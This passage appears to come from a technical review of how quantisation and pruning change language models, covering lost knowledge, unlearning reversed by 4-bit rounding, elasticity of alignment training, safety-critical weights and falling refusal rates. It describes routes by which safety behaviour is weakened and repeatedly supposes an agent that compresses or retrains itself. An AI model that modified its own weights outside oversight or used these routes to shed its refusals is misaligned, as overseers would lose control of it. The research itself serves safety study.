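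These figures show that low confidence is a poor guide to which facts the model has lost. Confidence did fall to about 0.03 in the 2-bit GPTQ copy, but that copy got only 1% of the questions right, so the damage was obvious anyway. The figures don't prove that compression made the model overconfident, because some answers with a confidence of 0.6 will be wrong even if the confidence scale is accurate.

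### Whether rare knowledge goes first

The idea that compression harms rare cases most comes largely from work on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains. Quantising the weights to 8-bit integers had a more even effect, with 119 classes affected, compared with 372 after pruning 70% of the weights.

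Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that pruning affected, which they called pruning-identified exemplars. For these images, the pruned networks' most common label differed from the unpruned networks' most common label. At 90% pruning, about 10% of the test images were exemplars. These images were already difficult, since an unpruned network classified only 40% of them correctly.

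The 85 participants in one study judged that 44% of these exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. Many of the exemplars were therefore ambiguous, which does not make them rare. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of photographs in each class, so it is a poor test of how pruning treats rare classes.

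Some of the exemplars probably reflect differences between training runs rather than compression, because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each method. Storing the weights in 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but still produced 2,019 exemplars, nearly as many as pruning half the weights (2,193). Pruning 90% of the weights produced 5,136, well above both figures.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested rarity more directly, with chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. In the X-ray training set, the most common class had 507 times as many images as the rarest. They pruned up to 95% of the weights in two kinds of network, using four methods that included magnitude pruning and random removal. Rarer conditions generally lost a fifth of their original score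 at lower levels of pruning than common ones did, and had lost more at the highest level. They suggest that a network learns common diseases through many overlapping features, but relies on a few easily pruned weights to recognise a rare one.

The measure, average precision, may account for part of this pattern. It is high if a model ranks the images that show a condition above those that don't, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of images in the class. In the test set, that share is about 0.38 for the most common X-ray class and 0.003 for the rarest. If the original scores were, say, 0.7 and 0.1, a model reduced to random ranking would lose 46% of its score on the common class and 97% on the rare one. The rare class would also reach a 20% loss sooner, even if pruning damaged both equally. Only a few classes are common enough for this to matter much, so it probably doesn't explain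 the whole trend.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite in language models. They divided the PopQA questions into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Compressed models usually stayed most accurate on the popular subjects, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy there than on less popular ones. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the least popular group kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the whole set did.

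Suppose a model correctly answers 45% of questions about popular subjects and 15% of those about obscure ones, and compression reduces these scores to 30% and 12%. The model still knows more about the popular subjects, but it has kept two thirds of its original score on them and four fifths on the obscure ones. Both statements can be true of one model because the first compares absolute scores and the second compares relative change. This doesn't explain why Khalid and colleagues, who also measured relative change, found that rare classes lost more.

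The pruning method doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies included magnitude pruning without retraining. The type of model might explain it. Khalid and colleagues used image networks with at most about 26 million parameters, trained on a fixed list of conditions, while Wu and colleagues used language models that are hundreds of times larger and have to generate their answers. The studies also define rarity differently. Khalid and colleagues count training images, while Wu and colleagues count page views, which may not match how often a fact appeared in a model's training data.

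The baseline probably matters as well. A model knows few obscure facts before compression, so a few lucky new answers afterwards can raise its retention considerably. It may also have been guessing from general patterns, such as that an unfamiliar athlete plays football, and these patterns could survive compression better than the facts.

Results on a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, give some support to this explanation. The least popular group had better retention than the most popular in 82 of 105 cases. But when Wu and colleagues counted only the answers that went from right to wrong, the most popular group lost a larger share in 48 cases. In at least 34 cases, the least popular group's better retention probably came from newly correct answers. On PopQA, the popular group still lost a larger share by this count in 93 cases, so lucky answers can't be the whole explanation there.

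Researchers would need two things to settle the question: a language model with a known count of how often each fact appeared in its training data, and a measure that corrects for guessing. Until then, an agent that knows of a rare drug interaction has no general rule for predicting whether compression will remove that fact before better-known ones, so it would have to test for that fact specifically.

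### Why larger models may repair less damage

Larger models usually tolerate compression better. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen3 models with Wanda, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 12% of its GSM8K score, the 8-billion kept 72%, and the 14-billion kept 88%. But the trend isn't reliable for every method. The 32-billion model scored 71.7% before pruning and 72.6% after Wanda, but 0.8% after SparseGPT.

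Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give a reason to be cautious about this advantage. They studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John hands a drink to. A model should complete them with "Mary". Certain attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, find the right name and raise its score, while others lower it. The team disabled some of the heads that find the name, then compared how much support for "Mary" those heads had contributed with how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell. The difference is how much the rest of the network repaired.

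One comparison covered six Pythia models trained on the same data, each with an equal initial loss of 0.5 points of score. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored 0.55 points, so the right name, "Mary", ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 points remained lost. Much of the small model's recovery came from the attention heads that lower the right name's score. They had been subtracting 1.1 points, and they subtracted less once the name had less support. In the large model, these heads had been subtracting only 0.2 points, so they could restore little by subtracting less. Other heads also restored less than in the small model.

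Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they quantised the relevant heads to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. When they removed half of all attention heads, repair declined with model size if the removed heads included many that find the name, but it showed no steady trend if they chose the heads at random.

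These results cover only one type of sentence, and the simulated compression deliberately spared the heads that lower the correct name's score. The effect on answers was also small. The 12-billion-parameter model originally favoured "Mary" by 4.3 points, so a loss of 0.38 would seldom change its choice.

Gupta and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of von Rad and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues gave models of different sizes equal damage, while von Rad and colleagues gave them equal compression. The same compression could damage a larger model less, so the larger model could do better overall even if it repaired less of that damage.

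Repair also makes damage harder to detect. When Gupta and colleagues crudely quantised ten heads in the smallest model, those heads lost 1.70 points of support for the right name, but that name's lead fell by only 0.54. A test of the answers would have missed most of the damage, and a second round of compression could remove the parts of the network that were compensating for it.

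## Whether alignment training is stored more weakly than earlier knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In alignment training, developers then use far less data to teach it to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and give the kinds of answers people prefer. Because alignment training comes last and often changes the weights very little, some researchers suspect that its effects are lost first when the model is altered. If they are right, a self-modifying agent that compressed itself to save memory would lose its values before its skills.

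### What rounding does to a small change

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far each stage of training moved the weights of several open models. A long stretch of pretraining moved them by about 37% of their overall size, and training on example answers moved them by about 15%. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning moved them by only about 0.01% to 0.15%.

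Rounding can erase a small change to a weight or enlarge it. With a grid step of 0.1, a weight that training moves from 0.12 to 0.14 rounds to 0.1 both before and after, so the change disappears. A weight that moves from 0.14 to 0.16 rounds to 0.1 before and 0.2 after, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. If many weights lie at random positions between grid points, a shift of 0.02 moves a fifth of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those jumps by 0.1 and the rest stay put, so rounding makes the change noisier but leaves its average at 0.02.

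The averaging fails when the weights are already on the grid, because rounding then removes any change smaller than half a step. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, found this problem when they trained Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, to make fewer mistakes in long coding tasks. They computed an update at high precision and added it to weights in a 16-bit format. The median change was 1.5% of a grid step, and only 2.6% of the changes reached half a step. Rounding removed 66% of the update's size, and the remainder pointed in a very different direction from the original update (a cosine similarity of about 0.26). When they added the same update to a copy in a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, it lost 93% of its size, and the 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

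These figures come from a company describing its own product and concern coding habits, but the arithmetic would be the same for values. An agent that keeps its weights in 4 bits could train itself to follow a new rule, round the result and end up with the same weights it started with. Sandha and colleagues avoided this by rounding the weights at every training step, so that training could use the changes that would survive. Their model scored 69.1 on a test of computer tasks, compared with 60.7 for the original. After rounding, an ordinary update trained on the same data kept the same share of its size but lost most of its benefit.

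Released models have been rounded in a similar way. In the OLMo models, 39% of the entries in the preference-training update and 52% of those in the reinforcement-learning update are exactly zero, according to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026). This rounding may do little harm. Shiromani repeated one model's preference training and found that rounding to 16 bits left 48% of the weights at their starting values but changed the update's "leverage" by only 3%.

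Leverage compares an update's effect on the model's predictions with the effect of a random change of the same size. It was about 1 for pretraining, about 5 for training on example answers, and between 400 and 23,000 for preference training. Shiromani measures the effect by KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change. A leverage of 3,600, close to the average for preference training, therefore means that a random change would need to be 60 times as large to affect the predictions as much. Late updates can be tiny and still have a large effect on predictions, but leverage doesn't measure how well that effect survives damage.

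### Unlearning undone by quantisation

The clearest case of a late change that fails under compression comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then tried to remove part of that knowledge. They used gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text as an answer that people rejected. They ran each method alone and with two kinds of constraint that protect the model's other knowledge.

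The table gives results for the novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retraining constraint | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
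| NPO, retraining constraint | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, no constraint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Across both datasets and several measures, models with a constraint kept on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The percentages appear to compare each model with the original at the same precision, and the 4-bit original had lost some of the text. The model trained without the novels gained nothing from quantisation, so quantisation did not create the knowledge. After gradient ascent without a constraint, quantisation did not restore the knowledge, but only because the training had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

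Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wide steps of the 4-bit grid. Unlearning with a constraint moves the weights very little, so most weights in the original and unlearned models round to the same 4-bit values. An 8-bit grid has steps one sixteenth as wide, so it can preserve much smaller changes. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

They also tried larger updates, limited to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With this change, NPO with retraining scored zero on the novels even at 4 bits. But when they applied the same change to gradient ascent with retraining, the full-precision model's score on a test of general facts fell from 6.7 to zero. An update large enough to survive rounding may damage the model's other knowledge.

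This is evidence about storage, but the study did not test whether quantisation removes a value. Unlearning suppresses knowledge that a model already has. Refusal training could do the same, since a model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still know how. But refusal training might change the weights in a way that survives quantisation better than unlearning does.

### A late preference under two quantisers

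Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, did test a preference, although a trivial one. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a liking for pandas by training it on number sequences from a copy prompted to love pandas. The preference passes on even though the sequences contain no reference to pandas, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for its favourite animal, the model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on number sequences from an ordinary copy.

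Two 4-bit methods moved this preference in opposite directions. HQQ raised the probability to about 64%, and NF4 lowered it to about 29%, while the comparison models stayed near 17%. Relative to the comparison models, the preference was about 1.3 times its original strength after HQQ and 0.3 times after NF4. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by no more than 4%. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights without changing their sizes, the preference's strength ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times the original.

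They also trained models on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, and stopped when the preference was about as strong as in the first group. In these models, the preference stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its original strength under the same two methods. Both groups acquired the preference at the same late stage of training, so lateness can't explain why it was unstable in only one of them. The experiment covers one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind. A fuller test of the claim about late values would be to teach the same behaviour early in one model and late in another, then compress both.

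The panda result also complicates the explanation for failed unlearning. Both quantisers preserved more than 99% of the trained change along its original direction, as the averaging argument predicts for weights that don't start on the grid. If quantisation also preserved most of the unlearning update, unlearning did not fail simply because the old weights came back. Quantisation may have added errors that stopped the update from working.

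### Elasticity

An agent that keeps learning could also lose its alignment without any rounding. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training tends to move them back towards their pretrained behaviour.

The theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, and the compression rate γ is the encoded length divided by the original length. The theory compares datasets using a normalised compression rate, log M − γ, where M is the number of different responses the model can distinguish in the dataset. Encoding a response would take about log M bits if all M responses were equally likely, so the normalised rate is roughly the number of bits the model saves by having learned the dataset.

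The theorem concerns a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a still smaller one that someone adds later. If k is the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and l is the amount of new data relative to the alignment data, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new data will change the fit to the alignment data on the order of 1,000 times as much as it changes the fit to the pretraining data.

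Suppose, for example, that a model sees 99 pretraining examples of a certain request for every alignment example, and the response is a refusal in 10% of the pretraining examples and 90% of the alignment ones. The refusal probability that best fits all the data is 10.8%. This is so close to the pretraining rate that lowering it slightly hardly affects the fit to the pretraining data. The same reduction has 99 times as much effect per example on the fit to the alignment data, because 10.8% is far from the alignment rate.

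In this example, the fit to the alignment data gets worse and the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly better. When a model starts from the best joint fit, a small change that worsens one fit has to improve the other, or the starting point would not have been the best. In the theorem, however, both normalised rates rise. Ji and colleagues interpret this as both fits getting worse, but by their own definition a rise should mean a better fit. The theorem is therefore better support for the claim that the smaller dataset is more sensitive than for the claim that new data will always damage alignment.

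The proof also assumes that responses in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few responses are common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. Refusals are often formulaic, so alignment data may be concentrated on fewer responses than web text. The theorem also ignores the order of training. In the example, a model fitted to all the data at once would refuse only 10.8% of the time, while a real model that received its alignment training last could refuse most of the time.

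The experiments do not depend on these assumptions. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the closest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Part of the difference may be because earlier versions write more predictable answers, which are easier for any model to learn.

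The other main experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models having returned close to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

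They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews, whichever they trained on first. Elasticity therefore seems to affect late training in general, whether or not that training teaches values. None of these experiments involved quantising or pruning a model, so they are relevant to an agent that keeps learning after alignment but provide little evidence about one that only compresses its weights.

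### How few bits it takes to adapt a model

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If alignment only selects among abilities a model already has, it might take up very little memory.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model's weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ with the model's help:

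C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

A program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, all in compressed form. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), OLMo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K's math word problems. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on an instruction-following test required slightly more than 10 million bits. These lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs might exist, and they exclude standard software libraries.

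A behaviour with a short description can still be stored robustly. The 4,358 bits are the length of a program outside the model, and the shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts, which don't change the weights. The number therefore doesn't show how a trained model would store the same behaviour. A network could store one bit in 1,001 weights and read it by majority vote, so errors would have to flip at least 501 of them to change it. Even 1,000 copies of all 4,358 bits would take up less than a thousandth of one percent of a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format. By the logic of rate-distortion theory, a short rule that often matters should be among the last things a limited memory drops.

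Learning a task is also different from learning a value. A pretrained model can already do much of the arithmetic in GSM8K, so the program mainly has to get it to use that ability. A value has to determine what the model does when it could just as easily do something else, including in untested situations. Success 72% of the time is impressive on word problems, but an agent that asks for consent that often does not respect consent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

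### How much of alignment is superficial

Some of what alignment training teaches appears to be shallow. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) took LLaMA2 models without alignment training and trained only the output layer to imitate the aligned chat versions. This layer turns the network's final internal vector into a score for each possible next token.

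The new output layer eliminated harmful and toxic answers in the tests, just as full alignment had. But on average it recovered only 58% of the chat models' gains in mathematics and 78% of their gains in truthfulness. In one example, the modified model set out a shopping problem in neat steps, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Some of alignment's benefits must therefore depend on changes deeper in the network.

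Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to using the output layer to test superficiality. When they adapted models by changing only that layer, the programs were neither short nor accurate, so a change confined to one layer can still contain a lot of information. The safety result also depends on the test. The harmful requests were blunt, and a model can refuse them by changing its first few words. Chen and colleagues found that the original and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. A refusal score may therefore mostly measure the part of alignment that is easiest to add, and perhaps easiest to restore. When they attached the separately stored output layer to a model that had lost its alignment, they recovered 88% of the effect.

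### Locating the weights that matter for safety

Pruning can show whether safe behaviour depends on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama2-chat models were critical for safety but not for general usefulness. When they removed these weights, the models lost their safe behaviour but stayed useful.

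The team chose those weights deliberately, though, whereas ordinary compression doesn't single them out. The weights that matter for safety may also not be the ones where rounding does the most harm. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, quantised or added noise to one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a time and measured how much this weakened its safety training. The most sensitive layers did not consistently match those that the pruning methods SNIP and Wanda ranked as important. A pruning-based map of safety-critical weights could therefore mislead an agent about to quantise itself.

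Such a map can also change with training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method in which developers identify the neurons that contribute most to safe behaviour and gradually switch them off during further safety training, starting with the most important. The model has to relearn the behaviour elsewhere in the network, and the developers then restore the original neurons. Attacks that disable a small set of safety neurons no longer worked on models trained this way. Before pruning itself, an agent could use the same method to spread an important rule more widely, but the extra copies might use some of the capacity it was trying to save.

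## Refusals, ethics and bias in quantised and pruned models

Compressed models often score differently from their originals on tests of refusals, ethics and bias. Compression may have changed the model's dispositions, reduced its competence, or caused a small disturbance that changed its answer where the original was almost evenly split between two answers. Retraining a model to refuse won't help if it can no longer interpret requests correctly.

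### Refusals that fall while text quality holds

Developers often check a quantised model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar examined this shortcut with 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. The versions comprised six baselines, 11 copies quantised to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, and 34 copies in GGUF, a file format that people use to run models on their own computers.

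In nine copies, text quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. AWQ and GPTQ produced seven of the nine copies listed in the table. The quality measure, BERTScore, estimates how close in meaning a model's text is to a reference answer.

| Model | Method | Quality (points) | Refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
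| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, so each rate was probably measured on 220 answers. If so, the GPTQ copy of the smallest Llama refused 150 fewer requests than its baseline. Random flips among undecided answers would have produced gains as well as losses, so they can't explain a fall that large. An agent that chose between versions of itself by text quality would have preferred this copy to the original.

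Differences in software, rather than compression, may have caused the largest losses. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in others, and the baselines appear to be the highest-precision GGUF copies. Programs can format prompts differently, which may change how often a model refuses. At about 4 bits per weight, refusal rates as counted by the judge model moved by at most 2.7 points in the GGUF copies and by up to 57 points in the AWQ copies. A difference in software could also explain why the smallest Llama's text quality rose by eight points, which rounding would not normally cause.

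The GGUF copies at about 2 and 3 bits are better evidence, because they probably ran in the same program as their baselines. Refusals fell by 11 to 14 points in three of them, while quality stayed the same or nearly the same. Compression seems to weaken refusals without an obvious loss of quality, but perhaps much less than the table suggests.

Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures, in 36 pairings. Every pairing correlated positively in some of the six models and negatively in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six correlations in a pairing would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so mixed signs are unsurprising. The mixed signs support the advice to test safety directly, but they don't show that improving one makes the other worse.

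The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons. But the ratio was no higher in the copies that had stopped refusing, so the extra error doesn't explain why they stopped.

The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Copies that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four features of the wording flagged all nine copies and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk. Kadadekar fitted the score to the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on others. It also requires a sample of the model's refusals, and a tester who has that sample could count the refusals instead.

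### Quantisation methods that also train the model

Some quantisation methods fine-tune the model on example text to make up for rounding errors, and this training can affect refusals too. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured the share of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench that each copy answered. Before quantisation, Llama answered 0.3% of them and Gemma 9.2%. The table gives the results for Llama.

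| Method | Harmless text, 8-bit | Harmless text, 4-bit | Harmful examples, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Lost competence doesn't explain these failures. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, the 4-bit copies scored between 6.40 and 6.71, close to the original's 6.65.

Rounding probably does not explain most of the damage either, since the 8-bit copies were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones even though 8-bit rounding is much finer. The fine-tuning is a more likely cause, which would fit the elasticity described in the previous section. To confirm this, researchers would need to fine-tune an unquantised model on the same harmless text, and Chen and colleagues give no result for that.

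An unquantised Llama trained on the harmful examples answered 50.0% of harmful requests. With a larger set of such examples, it answered 80.0% and the 4-bit AQLM copy answered 80.5%. An agent that fine-tuned itself on its own records while quantising could therefore lose its refusals because of what those records contained, however many bits it used.

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it shows the effect of rounding more clearly. Chen and colleagues report that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama answered 42.4% of harmful requests in its worst of six conditions in a harder set of tests. Across all six, the original averaged 24.6% and the copy 36.4%. Quantisation thus added about 12 points on average, far less than the gap between 0.3% and 42.4%.

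Quantising models to very low bit widths clearly makes them answer more harmful requests. In a separate comparison, the share of harmful requests that AWQ copies answered rose from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. For QLoRA copies, it rose from 42.3% at 4 bits to 82.0% at 2 bits.

### Ethics scores and competence

Refusal tests cover only what a model declines to do, while the ethics questions that von Rad and colleagues used also cover moral judgement. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of the original model's score, alongside the knowledge scores from an earlier section. The safety score measures both whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it accepts harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fairness score covers stereotypes, disparagement and preferences between groups.

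| Method | Knowledge | Ethics | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 99 | 84 | 77 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 | 96 | 102 | 70 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 86 | 96 | 101 | 71 |
| Wanda, half removed | 84 | 89 | 101 | 85 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 | 82 | 99 | 90 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 72 | 96 | 94 |

Ethics scores fell roughly as much as knowledge scores. Across 17 compressed versions of Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B, the rank correlation between ethics and general performance was at least 0.73. Llama kept 72% of its ethics score after 2:4 Wanda pruning, and the drop therefore probably reflects lost competence. Guessing may account for much of the remaining score. If the original model answered 70% of a set of two-option moral questions correctly, a copy that guessed would get 50% right and so keep 71% of the original's score. The result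 gives no reason to think that the pruned model had begun to favour wrong actions. Qwen kept more of its knowledge after the same pruning, and also kept 92% of its ethics score.

Safety scores had almost no correlation with performance (−0.04), although with 17 versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45. The 2:4 Wanda copy kept 96% of its safety score while doing little better than chance on the MMLU exam. A model this impaired may be unable to give useful help with a harmful request, and a tester would then score it as safe. The scores are also uncertain because the software that classified many of the answers agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled answers in the hardest part of the safety test.

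With GPTQ, Llama kept 84% of its safety score and Qwen kept 87%. Both kept at least 99% of their knowledge, so incompetence can't explain the drop in safety. This independently supports Kadadekar's finding that GPTQ can weaken refusals, though the effect here was smaller. AWQ did better: Llama kept 98% of its safety score and Qwen kept 93%.

For Llama, the fairness column ranks the methods in almost the reverse order of the knowledge column, so the most heavily damaged copies look the fairest. A model that answers nearly at random has no consistent preference between groups, so a high fairness score after severe pruning is weak evidence of fair treatment. Qwen's fairness scores did not follow this pattern and ranged from 58% to 103% across the same methods.

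### Bias tests and undecided answers

In BBQ, a common bias benchmark, a model chooses which of two people from different social groups fits a description, or answers that this can't be determined. The last option is correct for about half of the questions. Von Rad and colleagues found that 2:4 Wanda pruning reduced Llama's accuracy on BBQ from 79% to 37%. Guessing gives 33%, so the pruned model had lost most of its ability to do the task.

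The 8-bit SmoothQuant copy's result is more puzzling. Its accuracy on BBQ fell to 57%, although it kept 97% of the original's knowledge score. BBQ has over 58,000 questions, so the fall is too large to be sampling error. The copy may have named a person more often when the text gave no grounds for doing so, but total accuracy doesn't show which answers changed.

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared individual answers. They quantised ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each and tested the 50 copies on 13 bias benchmarks with about 85,000 questions. Only 11.4% of total scores changed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, and these changes went in each direction about equally often.

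Many answers changed even where the totals did not. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased. On FMT10K, which uses multi-turn conversations, 21% flipped. Hua and colleagues suggest that changes in both directions may explain why some earlier studies found that quantisation reduced bias, while others found that it increased bias or had no effect.

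As in Dutta and colleagues' exam results, the flips were concentrated among answers the original model had been unsure about. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, where the model gives one option all the probability, to 1, where all options are equally likely. Answers above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time on most benchmarks. When the team trained models to be less certain before quantising them, more answers changed. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips, though the training may also have altered other things.

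On BBQ, the typical uncertainty was about 0.63, the value for a model that splits its probability equally between two of three options (log 2 / log 3). Hua and colleagues report that the third option, "can't be determined", received almost no probability. The models were therefore choosing between the two people almost at random, and were already failing the test before quantisation. The answers that changed after quantisation reflect noise near a decision boundary.

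Even that failure may depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Hua and colleagues counted the option whose words had the highest average probability as the model's answer. Von Rad and colleagues' figure of 79% for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B covers all of BBQ, so that model must have chosen "can't be determined" for at least 58% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Both teams tested this model, and their methods seem to give very different results for its bias.

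The 21% for FMT10K depends on a classifier, Llama Guard 3, which labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. One student checked its labels on three other sets of replies, and agreed with 64% of the flips between safe and unsafe that it flagged and 88% of the cases it marked as unchanged. If the same rates held on FMT10K, about 134 of the 210 flips flagged per 1,000 answers would be real, and the classifier would have missed another 95. The true total would be close to 210, but more than a third of the flagged flips would be false. Some real flips would also have occurred between two runs of the original model, as Kübler and colleagues point out about flips in general.

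Using more bits reduced the changes. Rounding to 8 bits changed about 2% of total scores significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Average scores can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across all copies, biased answers on BBQ rose by 1.6% about men and fell by 1.1% about short people. In individual copies, the changes reached +18.6% for men and −14.1% for short people. These are the extremes from many combinations of copy and group, some of which would show large changes by chance, so they don't suggest that quantisation generally reduces biased answers about short people.

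A flip can matter even if it is only noise. If a compressed agent always picks its most likely answer, it will repeat a changed answer every time the same case arises. It might then refuse a borderline applicant each time, even though compression had not changed its overall approval rate.

### Adding safety to the quantisation objective

Developers can add a second term to the output error that calibration-based quantisation minimises:

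total error = output error + λ × safety error

Here λ sets how much the safety error counts. Suppose there are two ways to round a group of weights. The first has an output error of 1.00 and lowers the probability of refusing a certain harmful request from 0.90 to 0.60. The second has an output error of 1.10 and lowers it only to 0.88. Ordinary quantisation picks the first. If the safety error is the fall in probability and λ is 1, the totals are 1.30 and 1.12, so quantisation picks the second. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 1.090 and 1.106, so the weight on safety is too small to change the original choice, as with the gas level in the warehouse example.

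A contrastive alignment loss, one of the repairs that Kadadekar cites, could serve as the safety term. A contrastive loss rewards a model for being close to one example and far from another. For the quantised copy, these could be the aligned model's answer and the answer the same model gave before alignment training. The term would then concentrate on cases where alignment training had changed the model's answer.

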